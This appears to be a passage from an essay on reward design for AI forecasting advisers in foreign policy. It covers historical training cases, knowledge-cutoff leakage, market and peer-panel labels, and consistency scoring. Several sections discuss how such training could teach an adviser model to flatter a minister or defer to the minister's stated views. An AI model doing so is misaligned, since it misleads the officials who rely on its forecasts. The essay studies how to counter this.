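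(10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

The model would learn to exaggerate the risk of war about ninefold. If developers multiply the penalty for every question about war, whatever the outcome, the honest forecast still scores best.

The order of the questions can matter as much as their weight. Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to their 52,183 open ones. In random order, each batch of 256 would have contained fewer than ten yes-or-no questions on average. They put these questions in separate batches instead, and found this crucial for good performance on them. A small group of questions about alliances might also need separate batches.

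Developers can also sample questions by horizon. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a test set that favours longer Polymarket events and limits the number of short ones, and developers could choose training questions in the same way. *Forecast-Dojo* balances horizons with a rule that the number of forecast dates per event grows with the square root of the event's length, up to ten. An event with 16 available days gets four dates and one with 100 days gets ten, which stops long events from dominating the set. Since all the dates for one event share the same outcome, adding more would give the model practice with changing evidence but no new outcome to learn from. Neither method can supply a ten-year question to a model with a recent knowledge cutoff.

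For questions that far away, *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes clusters of small questions that bear on a large one. To judge whether an alliance will hold, for example, forecasters would ask whether the next joint exercise will go ahead and whether the ally will meet its spending target. An outcome reward can score each of these within months.

The answers then have to change the estimate for the large question. Suppose the minister's staff think that there is an 80% chance that the alliance is sound. They expect a sound alliance to hold its planned exercise 90% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time. If the ally cancels the exercise, the chance that the alliance is sound falls to

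(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.5

If the ally also misses a summit, and the staff treat this as a separate, equally strong sign, the chance falls to 20%. But one budget dispute might have caused both, in which case the missed summit adds little evidence and the estimate should stay near 50%. In a large cluster, one piece of bad news can easily be counted many times.

How informative small questions are depends on how they are chosen. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts about which earlier events would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then asked superforecasters how much learning whether each event happened would change their own estimates. The questions from the interviews that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. This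 measures how much the superforecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should.

An outcome reward leaves the same gap. It can train a model to forecast whether the exercise will take place, but it never scores the 90% and 60% that connect the exercise to the alliance. If an unsound alliance would still hold its exercises 85% of the time rather than 60%, the cancellation should lower the estimate to 73%, not 50%. The staff would have to use judgement to choose between the two estimates, however accurate the model's forecasts of exercises became.

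## Past policy episodes as training cases

Waiting ten years to score a forecast about an alliance is impractical, but developers can use the many past cases whose outcomes are known, such as an alliance from 1950. They have to put the model in the position of an official who didn't know the outcome, which is difficult because the model has usually read about it.

### Building a case

A past episode becomes a training case in five steps:

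1. Developers choose a decision date.
2. They collect what officials could have known by then, such as cables, intelligence reports, newspapers and statistics as first published.
3. They remove everything later, including notes and titles that archivists added.
4. The model forecasts the results of the option under discussion and proposes alternatives.
5. A program scores the forecasts against the record, using resolution rules that someone wrote without looking at the outcome.

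FutureSearch already does much of this for recent events. Its benchmark, Bench to the Future, pairs each of 1,907 resolved questions with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the answer was known. For older decisions, historians would have to assemble the documents by hand.

The Bay of Pigs invasion is a well-documented example. In April 1961 President Kennedy had to decide whether to let about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles invade Cuba. He polled his advisers on 4 April, which can serve as the decision date. The exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

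| Question on 4 April 1961 | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|
| If the exiles land, will they still hold territory two weeks later? | Yes. They did not. |
| If they land, will a large uprising against Castro follow within two weeks? | Yes, if a rule defines "large". None did. |
| If they land, will Kennedy publicly accept responsibility within two weeks? | Yes. He did. |
| Would more air strikes have saved the landing? | No, because Kennedy cut them back. |
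| What would have happened if Kennedy had cancelled the invasion? | No, because he approved it. |
| Should he approve it? | No. The answer also depends on what he valued. |

A program can score the first three forecasts only because Kennedy went ahead. But on 16 April, after the decision date, he cancelled an air strike planned for the next morning, so the recorded outcome is that of a weaker plan. Developers could ask the AI adviser to allow for later changes when it estimates the chance of success, or they could move the decision date to just after the cancellation.

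Checking the model's answer against a list of the alternatives that officials discussed could show whether it overlooked one, but not which was best. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI, also doesn't show which action is best. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Swapping the countries involved produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible actions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

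Jensen and colleagues state that their questions have no ground truth, so the benchmark measures preferences, not correctness. A ministry that rewarded the less escalatory answers would train the model to favor a policy. Swapping the countries in the questions is more useful because it shows when a model's advice depends on which country is asking. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Some of these differences could be justified by the countries' circumstances, but a ministry would want to know the reasons.

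### When the model knows the ending

The training data of any general-purpose model includes accounts of how the Bay of Pigs invasion failed. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as memory moving a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. For a famous crisis, memory may move the forecast nearly all the way. Training on such a case would teach the model little about forecasting and could reinforce its recall of the outcome.

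The simplest countermeasure is a prompt that tells the model to assume it never learned anything after a given date, however familiar the information seems. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such prompts, including on 689 questions that don't name the later events but whose answers depend on them. This indirect influence matters most here, because a model could avoid mentioning that the landing failed and still rate the landing's chances too low.

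*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared nine models' forecasts on 470 Metaculus questions that had resolved before or after each model's real knowledge cutoff. The models would have done equally well on both groups if the instruction to simulate ignorance had worked, but they did not. Legitimate background knowledge may explain part of the difference.

Developers can instead disguise the case. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces the names in each event and moves all its dates by the same random amount, up to 180 days, which preserves the intervals between them. Three other language models then try to identify the event. Restoring the real names and dates improved the models' calibration scores by only 1.0 point on average, so memorised names seem to have helped little.

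Removing names often doesn't stop a model from recognising the source. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini could name the company in 66.88% of transcripts after a program had masked the names. When a language model rewrote the text more thoroughly, the share fell to 9.04%. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might recognise more.

Famous crises are harder to disguise than companies. A superpower's plan to land exiles on a nearby island is recognisable without names, and shifting the dates by 180 days doesn't conceal that it took place during the Cold War. Developers could turn the island into an inland province, but that would also change the invasion's chances of success. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that disguising a text can remove facts a question depends on. In one case, the disguised text led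 a model to conclude wrongly that the euro had lost value.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) removes names from a model's pretraining text. Such a model could in principle learn how blockades work without learning how any particular one ended. But the method missed about 10–13% of the mentions, and a description can identify a country as clearly as its name does.

Another solution is to ask about historical records that nobody has published yet. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which historians make predictions, called retrodictions, about the contents of newly released documents. One historian, for example, had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States ceased to be an issue in 1940. Later archival finds showed that the unpaid debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

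Britain's National Archives withhold many government papers for twenty years, so each release could supply new training questions. A model trained before the release can't have read the answers, unless they had leaked or appeared in memoirs. Ministers often ask what another government privately feared or intended, and retrodiction (inferring past facts) suits such questions. But the documents record only what happened, so they can't show what a different policy would have achieved.

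### Models that stop at a date

The surest way to keep a model from recalling an event is to train it only on earlier text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built a series of models this way for finance research. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions, including one trained only on text available up to 1999. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024.

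Other researchers use much earlier cutoffs. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. *History LLMs*, from daily.dev, describes the Ranke-4B family, which researchers at the University of Zurich are developing. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model whose training data stops at the end of 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a Classical Chinese model built for research on knowledge cutoffs.

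| Model | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (word fragments) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 0.77 billion | 26.5 billion | 1914 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion per model | each year from 2013 to 2024 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | end of 1930 |

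None of these models fits the Bay of Pigs. The training data for the Ranke model with a 1946 cutoff contains nothing about Castro, while the 1999 cutoff allows for decades of histories of the invasion. Copyright probably explains part of the gap between the cutoffs, since American works published before 1931 are free to use. The models with earlier cutoffs would better suit the crisis of July 1914. Researchers could give TypewriterLM the telegrams from that month, and its training data would contain nothing about the war that followed.

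Developers have to check that the training data contains no later text, such as a modern preface to an old book. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on short descriptions of historical events and measured surprise, which is higher when the model gives the wording a lower probability. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Surprise should be lower if the model had read about those events. But an average over many events could hide a few leaks, and a case is spoiled if the model has read how it ended.

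Luo and colleagues built a test of 2,344 events to check that the model had learned about events before its cutoff date but not later ones. They also restricted the answers used in its later training to words found in historical documents, because that stage can also introduce modern knowledge. The talkie team used a language model as a judge when training the conversational version of its model, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. A modern judge might give higher scores to answers that fit what happened later.

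The main weakness of these models is their limited ability, so a ministry wouldn't want one as its adviser. GPT-1914 imitated the style of its period better than a modern model did, but it also wrote, incoherently, that a photographic exposure "must not exceed one second at least". Talkie is much larger, but it was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 36 trillion used for Qwen3, the family of models that Turtel and colleagues trained in *Future-as-Label*.

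Talkie-lm could still help to measure leakage, because it also offers a second model with the same design and training compute, trained on modern text. Suppose both models forecast July 1914 from the same telegrams, and the modern one does far better on questions about the outbreak of war but only slightly better on questions about obscure trade disputes. Memory of what happened would be a likely explanation, because general ability should help on both kinds of question.

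He and colleagues found little sign of such an advantage when they used news to predict the next day's share prices. A trading strategy based on their date-limited model was about as profitable, for its risk, as strategies based on leading models. However, a model is far less likely to have memorized a share's price on a particular day than the outcome of a world war.

### Archives written with hindsight

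A date-limited model has not been trained on an episode's outcome, but the case file can still reveal it, because people decided what to write down, keep and publish after they knew how things had turned out.

In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in writing that an earlier version of the Bay of Pigs invasion plan had "a fair chance" of success. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that he had meant odds of about 30%, while Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. This explanation may be accurate, but it appeared in a history published in 1979, so a training case dated April 1961 should include only the original phrase.

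Selection bias is harder to notice. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021), a study of American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, illustrates how much of the material in real files later proves irrelevant. The diplomats often missed crucial developments and gave great importance to events that turned out to matter little. A historian who picks the twenty most relevant cables will tend to leave out the false alarms. A model trained on such files would learn that warnings usually come true, and would then alarm a minister who receives many of them.

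Developers could avoid this by choosing documents with a rule that ignores the outcome, such as taking every cable from one embassy in the month before the decision. But they can't recover what officials never wrote down or later destroyed. Gill and colleagues therefore advise historians to make predictions only where the missing evidence has a reasonable chance of appearing.

### Which episodes get remembered

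Historians write more about crises that ended in war than about those that ended peacefully. Suppose 1,000 disputes each carried a 4% risk of war, and 40 led to war while 960 did not. If a collection of cases includes 30 of the wars but only 48 of the peaceful disputes, 38% of its cases end in war. A model perfectly calibrated on this collection would forecast a 38% risk of war where the true risk is 4%.

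Developers could correct this by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of being included. Each war would count 1.33 times and each peaceful dispute 20 times, which restores the 4%. But nobody knows the inclusion rates, and weighting cannot add a dispute that diplomats settled so quietly that it left no record.

It is better to take every case from a source that was fixed before the outcomes were known. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this with a Canadian government intelligence unit's reports on the Middle East and Africa from March 2005 to December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgments. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and the analysts had attached numerical probabilities to 1,943 of those forecasts. Two outside experts then coded what had happened.

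The final set of 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of events. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, since events they called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. Some questions were probably easy, such as whether either of two countries would start an offensive war within six months. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the good scores.

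About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had worded them too loosely. To check whether excluding these forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, Mandel and Barnes assigned partial outcomes, such as 0.75 when the evidence mostly suggested that the event had occurred. The average score worsened only to 0.090. Developers could treat ambiguous historical outcomes in the same way, although historians may disagree about what value to assign.

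The study's forecasts covered at most about a year, so they don't provide cases for training an adviser on questions that take longer to resolve. The study also left out the 15% of judgments that were conditional, which are closest to a minister's question about what sanctions would do.

Old documents rarely contain numerical probabilities, and adding them later is risky. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* examines a study in which readers estimated the probabilities implied by intelligence reports. Their estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so they may have read their own opinions into the text. Developers can score the model without knowing what officials believed, but they can't reliably tell whether it would have been more accurate than those officials.

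### Only one history

Even a perfect case file records only one of many possible outcomes. If the Bay of Pigs landing had a 30% chance of success, its failure is weak evidence against an adviser who gave it 50%. The file also can't show what would have happened if Kennedy had chosen one of the options he rejected.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme on this problem. According to its description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, organisations draw lessons from failures by judging what would have worked instead, but there was little evidence that these lessons are usually right. IARPA explains that because history can't be rerun, the programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

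*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded contest in which teams of three each studied one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego. The teams spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about what would have happened under changed conditions. Each person listed at least five causes with their direction and strength, made a forecast, discussed it with the team and revised it.

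The researchers then looked for the best way to combine the team members' forecasts. Including each person's first forecast along with the revised one reduced the error by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had accurately predicted what actually happened in the simulation increased the error by 0.0019. These differences are small and reported without margins of error. Still, they don't support the assumption behind training advisers on outcomes, that people who are good at predicting real events are also good at judging alternatives.

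Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) test language models in a similar way in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They give the models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory and technology. The researchers can copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play both versions on to see what would have happened under the option not taken. They also suggest running the same position many times with different random numbers. An event with a 30% chance would typically occur in 25 to 35 of 100 runs, so its frequency is a much better test of a forecast than a single outcome.

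Models that forecast real events well also tended to do well in the game (rank correlation 0.43 across 30 models). Lee and colleagues warn that the game's opponents follow fixed rules, so skill against them may not carry over to human adversaries. A model trained on the game could learn to distinguish causes from coincidences, but it would also learn how Freeciv governments behave, which may mislead it about real ones.

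For real history, Scoblic and colleagues instead ask how much a changed past would alter analysts' forecasts. They estimated the views of four schools of thought on China, partly from interviews with 15 experts. By their estimates, if Taiwan had prepared its defences more thoroughly, the most worried school would have lowered the probability it gives to Chinese military aggression within ten years only from 39% to 32%. This method can show that a fierce dispute over past policy hardly affects anyone's forecasts, but not whether those forecasts are right.

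### Policy trials

Some governments have tested policies in a way that does show what would have happened without them. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The people who were not selected serve as a comparison group. Taubman and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, found that coverage raised visits to emergency departments by about 40%, although many had expected insurance to reduce them by letting patients see a doctor sooner.

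A trial like this makes a good training case. The model reads the design and the evidence available beforehand, forecasts the size of the effect, and receives a reward based on the measured result. Averaging over thousands of people also removes most of the luck that affects a single crisis.

Language models can predict the results of some experiments well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and this was no lower for studies that were still unpublished. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicted every effect to be twice its true size would still have a correlation of 1. Also, most of these experiments measured survey answers, which are easier to change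 than whether people find work or visit a hospital.

Published trials are a biased sample too. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American government teams. The researchers attribute much of the gap to selective publication. A model trained only on journal articles would therefore give ministers inflated estimates of what nudges achieve. Training it on a government team's complete records would make those estimates realistic.

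No government assigns sanctions or alliances at random, so randomized trials can't replace diplomatic cases. Trials can train a model to predict modest effects and account for what would have happened anyway, but no one has tested whether it would do the same in foreign policy.

### Analogies and base rates

Officials have long used past cases by analogy. The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt taught them to do it more carefully. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) advises officials to separate what they know about a situation from what is unclear and what they merely presume. When someone brings up a precedent, officials should list how it resembles the present and how it differs. In the sanctions case, they would list the rival's earlier talks as a similarity and the ally that now buys the rival's exports as a difference.

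A statistical forecaster would start from many cases instead of one. Suppose 6 of 20 past rounds of sanctions led to talks within six months, a base rate of 30%. An ally bought the blocked exports in 8 of the 20, and only 1 of those 8 (12.5%) led to talks. The smaller group resembles the minister's case more closely, but one more success would have doubled its rate to 25%.

Neustadt and May's method can help to choose which differences between cases to count separately, and the counts can show whether a striking difference has mattered before. Developers could ask the model to list the differences and give the counts before it forecasts. A checker could verify the listed facts, and developers could score the forecast probability against the outcome.

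Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new facts would change the decision. They took the question from Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, who asked it of experts planning mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. A historical case lets developers test the answer, because the later documents already exist. They could ask the model, as of 4 April 1961, how much losing an air strike would lower its forecast of the exiles' chances. They would then show it the 16 April cancellation and check whether its forecast fell by that amount.

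## What can be scored when no outcome arrives in time

Developers can replay old cases without waiting for an outcome, but this can't answer a minister's current question, such as whether sanctions will lead to a signed settlement within ten years. To reward a good answer this year, developers need a proxy, which is a signal they can score now in place of an outcome that is late, rare or unobservable. The simulated consequences in RLHS are one proxy. Developers can also use early events, other people's forecasts, the logical consistency of the model's own forecasts, or the quality of its reasoning. All of these can let the minister's opinion influence the reward again, though in different ways.

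### Early indicators

A conditional tree sets out in advance which early events should change a long-range estimate, and by how much. Suppose analysts put the chance of a settlement within ten years at 20% and the chance of talks within six months at 30%. They say that if talks take place, their estimate for the settlement will rise to 48%. This also fixes what they should think if there are no talks, because the two possibilities must average out to the present 20%:

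0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × x = 0.20, so x = 0.08

Talks should therefore raise the estimate by 28 points, and six months without talks should lower it by 12. An official who would be encouraged by talks but not discouraged by their absence is being inconsistent.

To compare possible indicators, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measured how far the answer to an early question c would be expected to move the probability of the final event U:

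value of information = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For the talks, the value is 0.098. Learning for certain whether there will be a settlement would score 0.50, so asking about the talks resolves about 19% of the uncertainty. Dramatic events can make poor indicators because they probably won't happen. A coup in the rival state might raise the chance of a settlement to 70%, but if a coup has a 1% chance, asking about it resolves only 1.2% of the uncertainty.

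In the study mentioned earlier, which used interviews about AI extinction risk, real indicators were much less informative than the talks in this example. Eight forecasters estimated that the best of the interview questions analysed, which was about large-scale deaths caused by AI, would resolve 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. For the best of the popular questions from forecasting platforms, the figure was 0.28%. These figures are rough because there were so few forecasters and some forecasts took less than a minute.

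Developers could turn the tree into a reward by scoring the adviser's ten-year forecast after six months, against 48% if talks have taken place and 8% if they haven't. If the tree is right, a forecast of 20% has the lowest average squared error, so the adviser still scores best by forecasting honestly. The proxy is also less noisy than the real outcome, which is always 0 or 1. By the earlier rule of thumb, telling a correct forecast of 20% from one of 40% takes about 64 independent ten-year outcomes, but only about 13 six-month results scored this way.

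That gain depends on the numbers in the tree, which the six-month results can't correct. Suppose officials who favour sanctions insist that talks would raise the chance of a settlement to 80%, and leave the other branch at 8%. The best-scoring forecast then becomes 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.08, or about 30%. The adviser would learn to reproduce the officials' optimism, even though each reward depends on a real event.

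The choice of indicators also depends on who is asked. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that experts worried about AI gave more weight to questions about its capabilities and alignment, while sceptical superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. A ministry could ask opponents of its policy to fill in a second tree, and finalise both trees before the six months begin. If the trees give very different targets, the developers shouldn't train on the early event as though it settled the dispute.

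### Market prices as labels

A prediction market's price gives a probability every day, long before the event resolves. Developers can use this price as the label and reward the model for coming close to it. Because the price is already a probability, luck affects it much less than it affects an outcome. If prices typically miss the true probability by 5 points in either direction, scoring against them takes about four questions to tell a correct forecast of 30% from an incorrect one of 40%. Scoring against outcomes takes about 340.

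Market prices used as labels can teach a weaker forecaster a lot, since Polymarket's prices were clearly more accurate than the best system that Turtel and colleagues trained. But once a model's forecasts become more accurate than the market's, this scoring penalizes them for differing from the price. And if prices for a type of question are always 5 percentage points too high, the model learns that error, and training on more questions only reinforces it.

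In a 2026 account, one developer described training a model first on Polymarket prices and then on how the questions actually resolved. The developer reported that training on prices was more stable and quickly improved performance on heavily traded questions, but the gains carried over poorly to other kinds. The developer suspected that, because busy markets attract a lot of commentary, the model had learned to find a good forecast online instead of working one out. This is one person's experience without a controlled comparison, but a model with this habit would be of little use on a question that nobody else has discussed.

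Prices are also less reliable for distant outcomes. Suppose every trader believes a settlement within ten years has a 90% chance, and each could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A ticket that pays $1 in ten years if there is a settlement is then worth about 61 cents to them, and a ticket on the opposite result is worth about 7 cents. Nobody has a reason to trade while the first ticket's price is between 61 and 93 cents, so the price could stay far from the 90% everyone believes. Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have committed.

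Traders in a prediction market don't know what a particular minister hopes to hear from the adviser, so the market price is a fairly good defence against flattery. But traders react to public statements. If a confident speech by the minister moves the price from 30% to 40% without revealing anything new, a model trained on the later price learns to defer to the speech. In a market with little money in it, the policy's supporters could move the price themselves. To check whether such movements were justified, developers could take questions that have resolved and compare the prices before and after the speeches with the outcomes.

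### Forecasters who predict each other

Most questions a minister asks have no prediction market. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking forecasters with strong records to predict each other's forecasts. The organiser divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

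This also lets the organiser ask about policies that nobody adopts. Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead here, as the earlier example of useless threats showed, so Karger and colleagues told forecasters to assume that the policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. Both teams can make forecasts about sanctions under that assumption, and the organiser can score each team against the other even if the minister never imposes sanctions.

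The researchers tested the method by asking 1,284 people to predict ten quantities that would be known within the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some people could win a prize for accuracy, others could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win only by lottery. The table gives the median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations (lower is better).

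| Basis of the prize | Central forecast | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Scoring forecasters on how well they matched the panel worked as well as scoring them on the truth for the central forecast, but slightly worse for the full range of estimates (p = 0.03). However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the method still depended on real outcomes. On a ten-year question, both teams would be guessing about each other without that link to outcomes.

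The researchers then used the method on the pandemic itself. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. Their rankings for 2020 agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both teams thought that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths.

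But the same forecasters were much too optimistic about the total number of deaths. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the actual figure had reached 317,000 by late September. This shows that careful people can share a large error, and a reward for matching them would have reinforced it. The poor forecast of the total doesn't prove that their ranking of policies was wrong, and some later research supported parts of that ranking.

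Averaging more forecasts reduces only the errors that the forecasters don't share. If each forecaster is typically off by 20 points and their errors are independent, the average of ten forecasts is off by about 6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is still off by about 15 points, and even a thousand forecasters would not bring it below 14. Language models trained on similar text are likely to have highly correlated errors, so averaging ten of them may be little better than using one.

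Forecasters can also converge on the minister's view. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could coordinate on a lazy answer, such as zero deaths from pandemics in the next century, and all collect the prize. In their model, one participant who always does the research is enough to prevent this, as long as the others know that such a person is taking part and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer. For the sanctions, the obvious lazy answer is the minister's announced 70%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% but expects the others to say 70% does best by saying 70%.

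Private information has a similar effect. If the adviser has read a secret report that justifies raising a forecast from 30% to 50%, but the panel hasn't, the adviser loses points for using it. Large teams that share what they know reduce this problem for public sources. If each of 50 members has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. For secret reports, the panel would need the same access as the adviser.

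To train an adviser model this way, developers could have the panel forecast without knowing the minister's view, then score the model's answer to the minister against the panel's median. This would penalise flattery, but it would also penalise justified deference to an official with a good record. If developers gave the panel the official's opinion and record, attributed to an unnamed source, the panel could also adjust its forecasts where that record justified it.

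Experiments with language models suggest that the form of the reward matters. Mytsyk and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), also tried three other ways of scoring a model's sampled answers against each other. Peer Truth Serum, which rewards rarer answers more, also reduced sycophancy, but two versions of Robust BTS, which give no extra reward for rarity, did not. The researchers conjecture that rewarding rarity counters sycophancy, though they tested only four methods on one set of questions. They also cite a warning that polling models for their common answer doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

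In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend asking forecasters to predict other forecasters' judgements, as a supplement to objective accuracy scores. A ministry using this method could mix in questions that resolve soon, without telling the panel which of them it will score against the outcome. The panel would then have a reason to seek the truth on all the short questions, but it would still know that a ten-year question can't be scored against its outcome this year.

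### Correcting a noisy substitute

Sometimes evidence about the outcome does arrive, but it is unreliable. Suppose the minister asks whether the rival will hold secret talks within six months. The press reports 60% of such talks, and wrongly reports talks in 10% of the cases where there were none. If developers treated these reports as the truth, the best-scoring forecast for a 30% chance would be

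0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score itself. Let m be the share of real events that the substitute misses, and f the share of non-events that it wrongly reports. If S₁ is the ordinary score when the event happens and S₀ the score when it doesn't, the corrected scores are

after a report: ((1 − f)S₁ − mS₀) / (1 − m − f)

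after no report: ((1 − m)S₀ − fS₁) / (1 − m − f)

A 30% forecast has Brier scores of S₁ = 0.49 and S₀ = 0.09. With m = 0.4 and f = 0.1, its corrected score is 0.81 after a press report and 0.01 without one. If talks took place, the average is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. If they didn't, it is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. On average, the model gets the same score it would have received if the truth were known, so honest forecasting is again the best strategy. The corrected scores are noisier, however, and in this case developers need about 3.6 times as many questions to tell two forecasts apart.

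The method needs the error rates, which are hard to measure for secret talks. Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from how often two or three reports on the same question agree. This requires many questions, knowledge of whether events or non-events are more common, and sources that err independently. If three newspapers copy the same wire story, they always agree, so their estimated error rates are zero. The method then corrects nothing, and the model learns to predict the wire story.

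*Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scores to decide which judges of scientific claims deserve more weight. It also warns that, without the true answers, the organisers can say little about whether they have found the best experts.

For the minister's adviser, the most dangerous substitute for the outcome would be the ministry's own assessment of its policy. If officials are quicker to record progress when the minister hopes for it, their error rates vary with the minister's wishes, and a single correction based on average rates would leave some of that bias in the reward. Developers should prefer a source whose errors don't depend on what the minister predicted, such as shipping records for a question about trade.

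### Forecasts that fit together

Developers can score a set of forecasts immediately by checking whether they contradict each other. Suppose an adviser model gives a 30% chance of talks, a 50% chance of a settlement if there are talks, and a 5% chance of both talks and a settlement. The first two forecasts imply that the last should be 15% (0.3 × 0.5). If the model had to buy and sell tickets on these events at prices set by its forecasts, an opponent could profit whatever happened. In the table, a full ticket pays $1 if its event happens.

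| Opponent's bet | Talks and settlement | Talks, no settlement | No talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket on "talks and settlement" for $0.05 | +$0.95 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Sell a ticket on "settlement if there are talks" for $0.50, refunded without talks | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Sell half a ticket on "talks" for $0.15 | −$0.35 | −$0.35 | +$0.15 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the size of such a guaranteed profit. It calculates the profit for a market with logarithmic payoffs, so the same gap scores higher when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 30% for talks and 60% for no talks add up to ten points less than 100% and score 0.011. Forecasts of 2% and 88% have the same gap but score 0.045. This suits advice about wars and other rare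 disasters, where a few points matter a great deal.

The researchers applied ten kinds of check to forecasters built from eight language models. They compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had resolved, leaving out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%. The check on conditional probabilities, shown in the example above, was the most informative, with a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

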